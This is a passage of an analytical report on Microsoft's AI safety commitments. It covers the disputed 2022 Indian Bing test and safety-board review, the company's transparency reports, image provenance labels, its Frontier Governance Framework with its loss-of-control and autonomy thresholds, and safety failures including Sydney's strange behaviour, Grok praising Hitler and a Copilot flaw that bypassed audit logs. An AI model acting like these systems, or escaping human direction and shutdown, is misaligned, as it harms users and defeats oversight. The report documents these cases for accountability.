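A second dispute about the Indian test concerns the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body through which Microsoft and OpenAI review powerful models before release. If Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the Indian public without the board's approval, it bypassed the most important check on the model. If it used an older model of its own, it may not have needed the board's approval.

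The blueprint does not mention the board, which Microsoft described five months later in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) dates the statement to 26 October 2023. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Their teams then had to give the board a detailed record of the risks they had found, measured and reduced. Microsoft wrote that it had set up the process with OpenAI in 2021 and had used it for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft carried out a separate safety review of each product afterwards. The statement also included a shorter version of the Bing case study, again with the phrase "conversational drift."

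In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, challenged this account in the New York Times. Some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing that Microsoft tested in India in 2022 contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after hearing that Bing was behaving strangely.

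Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied it, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. This differs slightly from Microsoft's statement to the British government, which credited the joint board's process with the review of GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the process began in 2021 and the board took its later form and name only after the review.

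Kokotajlo's allegation was second-hand. He had risked losing shares worth about $1.7 million by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI. That suggests he was sincere, but his colleagues could still have been wrong about the model. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the allegation was his only specific complaint in the article, but added that confidentiality agreements might explain why the group of former employees had offered so little detail.

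Microsoft's earlier statements don't settle the matter either. It told Semafor that the Indian tests began in 2020 with earlier models, but that doesn't show which model it was using two years later. According to the blueprint, Microsoft was already working with GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, so it could have used the model in India that November. In March 2023 it confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, as Fortune (2023) reported. The use of GPT-4 it had admitted therefore went back only to the February launch.

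The story returned in April 2026, in a New Yorker article about Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to the passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, an employee asked Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, whether she knew about "the breach" in India, which Altman had not mentioned in many hours of briefings. Farrow and Marantz write that Microsoft released "an early version of ChatGPT" in India without completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said that people there had more or less completely ignored it.

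This is better evidence than Kokotajlo's account alone, because it names a director and describes how she found out. But it is not entirely independent, because Hilton had signed the same open letter as Kokotajlo in 2024. The commentator takes the quoted passage to be about GPT-4, though the passage does not mention it. Windows Central named GPT-4 in its own account of the episode and also reported that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

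The Indian test came up in a federal court in Oakland, California, on 7 May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The court heard that OpenAI's push to bring products to market had compromised its commitment to safety, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). One witness, Rosie Campbell, had joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its preparations for more advanced AI. She testified about the Indian test but did not think that the model had posed any great risk, and her view matters because she is a critic. It suggests that the most serious question about India is whether Microsoft could skip a review when it was in a hurry, since a company that does so with a fairly harmless model may do it again with a dangerous one.

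Madhyamam Online reported that, after the New Yorker article appeared, Microsoft confirmed it had used GPT-4. That would reverse Shaw's denial, but a single second-hand report, without a dated statement from Microsoft, is not enough to establish such an important reversal.

Microsoft has admitted that it tested a chatbot in India before the launch and that the public version of February 2023 ran on GPT-4. The claims that the Indian test also used GPT-4 and that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's approval remain allegations, though several people from OpenAI have now supported at least part of them. Microsoft could resolve the first claim by publishing which model answered Gupta in November 2022.

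## What Microsoft promised to do itself, and what it did

In the blueprint, Microsoft made at least seven promises about its own conduct that are specific enough to check. It has kept most of them, at least loosely, but several required little of the company, and the evidence for three comes mainly from Microsoft itself.

| Promise | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the NIST framework to all AI services over summer 2023 | Microsoft describes its work in NIST's terms; outside auditors have certified some products against a different standard | Probably kept, on Microsoft's word |
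| Have independent experts red-team high-risk systems before release | A central team ran 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025 | Partly shown, on Microsoft's word |
| Publish a yearly transparency report | Reports in May 2024, June 2025 and September 2026 | Kept, a little late |
| Label AI images and video from Designer and Bing Image Creator | Anyone can inspect an image file for the label | Kept for images |
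| Support a public registry of high-risk AI systems | Microsoft publishes product documents, but these are no substitute for a registry | Nothing to show |
| Support the National AI Research Resource and give academics access to models | Microsoft supplies computing, models and staff to the government's pilot | Kept |
| Enlarge the responsible-AI staff | From 350 to more than 400 people during 2023 | Kept at first, on Microsoft's word; unclear since |

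### Promises that are hard to check from outside

By October 2023 Microsoft was using NIST's four headings to describe its safety work to the British government. This is weak evidence, because a company can put new headings on work it already does. The best outside check is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that Microsoft helped to write. Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, was certified in early 2025, and by September 2026 the company listed nine certified products, far short of "all our AI services". A certificate means that an auditor found a working system for managing risks, but it doesn't mean that the product is safe.

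The promise on red teaming was more demanding, and Microsoft was still setting up the process five months after making it. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a central AI Red Team, separate from the product teams, that carried out 67 operations in 2024. These covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, Microsoft's family of small models. Product teams also did their own red teaming.

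Whether this keeps the promise depends on which systems count as high-risk, which Microsoft decides. In the year to June 2026, it handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases and nearly 2,500 generative AI releases, far more than the hundred or so operations the central team runs each year. Many of those cases were probably small changes that didn't require specialists to attack the system. But without lists of high-risk systems and tests to compare, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the team missed any high-risk systems.

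Smith promised only that the responsible AI staff would grow in the next financial year, and it did. Microsoft counted more than 400 people at the end of 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reports that more than half of them worked on responsible AI full-time and that some of the additions were existing employees. The number of full-time staff is a better sign of effort than the total, and it must have risen from roughly 125 to over 200, since only a little over a third of the original 350 had been full-time.

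The group was still small. The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), an advocacy group's critique, counted the 400 as about 300 full-time posts and estimated that they made up at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. That estimate is rough because it relies on an outside count of AI employees from March 2023. Microsoft could easily provide a better one, but the governance chapters of its next two reports describe roles and training courses without giving a new total.

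### What the transparency reports disclose

Microsoft has published its annual transparency reports about 14 months apart. The first came out on 1 May 2024 and the second on 20 June 2025, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* (2025). The third, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), followed on 1 September 2026.

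According to its reports, Microsoft had processed more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions by June 2026, compared with about 600 reviews when it published the blueprint. The increase of about 1,300 over 37 months averages about 35 a month, roughly two and a half times the rate just before the blueprint. Smith's claim that the pace was quickening would therefore be fair now. More than 30% of the latest year's cases involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

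Reviews of generative AI products rose too, from more than 1,300 in 2024 to nearly 2,500 in the 12 months to June 2026. These counts leave out the first half of 2025 because Microsoft changed its reporting year.

Microsoft was frank about some of the test results. When testers played recordings of people's voices to a Phi-4 model, it guessed at personal traits such as personality or country of origin in 27% of the tests. An instruction not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. Microsoft published the model's weights, so other researchers can try to reproduce these results.

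The most important omission is the outcome of the reviews. The chapters on release decisions in the 2025 and 2026 reports don't give the number of products that reviewers delayed, restricted or refused, and every case study in them ends with a release. The blueprint at least described Microsoft refusing a sale to the California police department. A count of reviews measures only how busy the reviewers were, since a system that approved everything could produce the same count.

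### How the labels work, and how they get lost

The labelling promise is the easiest to verify. According to its 2025 report, by 2023 Microsoft was automatically attaching signed provenance metadata, which records where a file came from, to images from Bing Image Creator, Designer and several other products. The metadata follows the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations that Microsoft co-founded.

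If someone asks Bing Image Creator for a picture of a flooded street, the software records which tool made the picture and computes a hash, a sort of fingerprint, from the image data. It then signs the record with a secret key. A newspaper that receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature against a public certificate. The check fails if anyone changed the picture or the record after signing.

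The record can be lost because it is stored in the file alongside the picture. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites remove it when they compress an upload. An unlabelled picture of a flood could therefore be a real photograph, an AI image that has lost its label, or an AI image from a model that never added one. Microsoft now combines this metadata with watermarks, which are faint patterns in the image itself. These can survive a screenshot, although heavy editing may destroy them.

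Microsoft kept its promise about images, but the public still cannot "know the content" as Microsoft had hoped. Labels help honest publishers prove where a picture came from, but are much less useful against fraudsters, who can remove them.

### The registry and the researchers

Microsoft promised to "support" a national registry where the public could see which high-risk systems are in use, where, and with what safeguards. Only a government can create such a registry, so Microsoft could hardly break this promise. For its own products, Microsoft published 33 "transparency notes" between 2019 and the first report, and 20 cards for applications and platforms in 2026. These describe what a product can do and where it tends to fail, but a patient couldn't use them to find out whether the local hospital is using it. Microsoft's new internal rules also require teams to record the outside AI applications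 they deploy, but in an internal registry rather than a public one.

Microsoft has done more for researchers. It supplies cloud computing, models and technical help to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American government programme that gives academics computing power and data. In 2025 it also began a programme on AI agents, which supports 12 research projects and builds on the programme it had promised to expand.

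In 2026 Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance, which gives unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Academics who rely on a company for access to its models have a reason to soften their criticism, and the unrestricted funding partly avoids this problem.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2024 Microsoft and 15 other organisations promised governments that they would set out how they handle the most dangerous abilities of advanced models. Microsoft responded with its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025. In the first version, Microsoft tracked three abilities: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and working autonomously. The current version, from February 2026, adds loss of control and harmful manipulation.

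The process begins with a screening. Microsoft runs its most advanced models through difficult general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering, during and after training and again before release. It repeats the screening at least every six months. A model that does well enough goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out its full abilities, for example by giving it extra tools or training. They then rate each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. The two upper levels are these:

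| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Meaningfully helps someone with a science education to make a known weapon, or an expert to make a new one | Helps an expert to make a highly dangerous new weapon, or makes a known one much easier for a person with little skill |
| Cyberattacks | Helps a person of low to medium skill to carry out highly destructive attacks | Helps a person of low skill to exploit major weaknesses, or experts to defeat hardened targets |
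| Autonomy | Does several days' worth of general human work, or most coding at expert level | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the human cost |

Microsoft must not release a model rated high or critical until safeguards have brought the rating down to medium. If it cannot find adequate safeguards, it must pause development and deployment. Senior executives make the final decision, advised by staff who must argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

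This is a serious procedure, and the promise to pause is its strongest part. But Microsoft decides when the promise applies, and the thresholds leave it a lot of room because they use vague terms such as "meaningful" help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, found this problem across the industry. It scored every provider it covered below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, partly because many thresholds used unmeasurable terms. Most providers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The scores cover only what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly.

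Microsoft has since added a passage on finding new risks through open-ended red teaming and advice from outside experts. It has made less progress on loss of control, where the assessment found safeguards "vastly underdeveloped" in general. The 2026 framework defines this danger as a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down, but sets no threshold for it because Microsoft is still researching how to test for it. The framework sets no threshold for manipulation either. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report states that the changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy."

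The framework also mainly governs models that Microsoft develops itself, which leaves a gap where Microsoft's business is largest. It requires a screening of another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, like the example discussed earlier, that means more than 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold for a whole new model. Putting an OpenAI model into Copilot unchanged would not trigger the screening. Such a model still goes through Microsoft's other reviews, but the promise to pause appears not to cover it.

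### How the safeguards held up later

Microsoft showed some restraint with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. An earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025. The Verge reported the next month that Microsoft had red-teamed Grok 4, disliked the results and limited it to a private preview for selected customers. Microsoft released the model more widely in late September. This suggests that testing can slow a launch, though Microsoft has less to lose from delaying a supplier's model than from delaying its own.

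Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, reflects less well on the company. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who did not work on the product, began testing it in his own time in late 2023. He found that it produced violent and sexualised images, sometimes in response to harmless requests. For example, the prompt "car accident" could produce an image of a woman in her underwear beside a wrecked car. Jones reported the problem internally and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. Still dissatisfied after three months, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March 2024. Within days of the press coverage, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had used.

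As with the complaints from India about Sydney, someone had reported the fault well before Microsoft acted decisively. In its 2025 transparency report, Microsoft wrote that none of its "incident-level events" in 2024 came from malfunctions or harmless use. That claim is consistent with Jones's findings only if they did not qualify as an incident, so it depends heavily on Microsoft's definition.

Microsoft appears to have tested its later image models more carefully. Testers of MAI-Image-1, launched in 2025, noticed that prompts such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even though the prompts didn't mention them. They tightened the filter, accepting that it would also block some harmless images. For the next version, staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 images and found very few that might be harmful. Even finding no harmful images in a random sample of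 2,000 would be consistent with a rate of about one in 670. Microsoft has also extended its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

The most damaging outside finding concerns security. In May and June 2023, while Microsoft was promoting the blueprint, hackers linked to China were reading American officials' email through the company's cloud. They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital passes that let users into their accounts. They broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, whose staff discovered the intrusion.

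The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included experts from industry, concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised the company for taking months to correct a mistaken explanation of the theft. Smith told a House committee that June that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. The company also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

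Cybersecurity was the first condition Microsoft had proposed for a data-centre licence. A strict regulator would have had good grounds to refuse Microsoft a licence in 2023, but could hardly have done so, because the government's email and OpenAI's models both ran on Microsoft's cloud. The theft also matters for the provenance labels, which also depend on secret keys. Anyone who stole one of those keys could put a valid signature on a fake.

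Microsoft's 2026 report describes a more recent fault. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open a company's files without leaving a trace in the main audit log, which administrators use to see who has read which files. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault, and repaired it. The second set of logs served as a backup, but it belonged to Microsoft, so customers had to rely on the company to tell them whether anyone had read their files.
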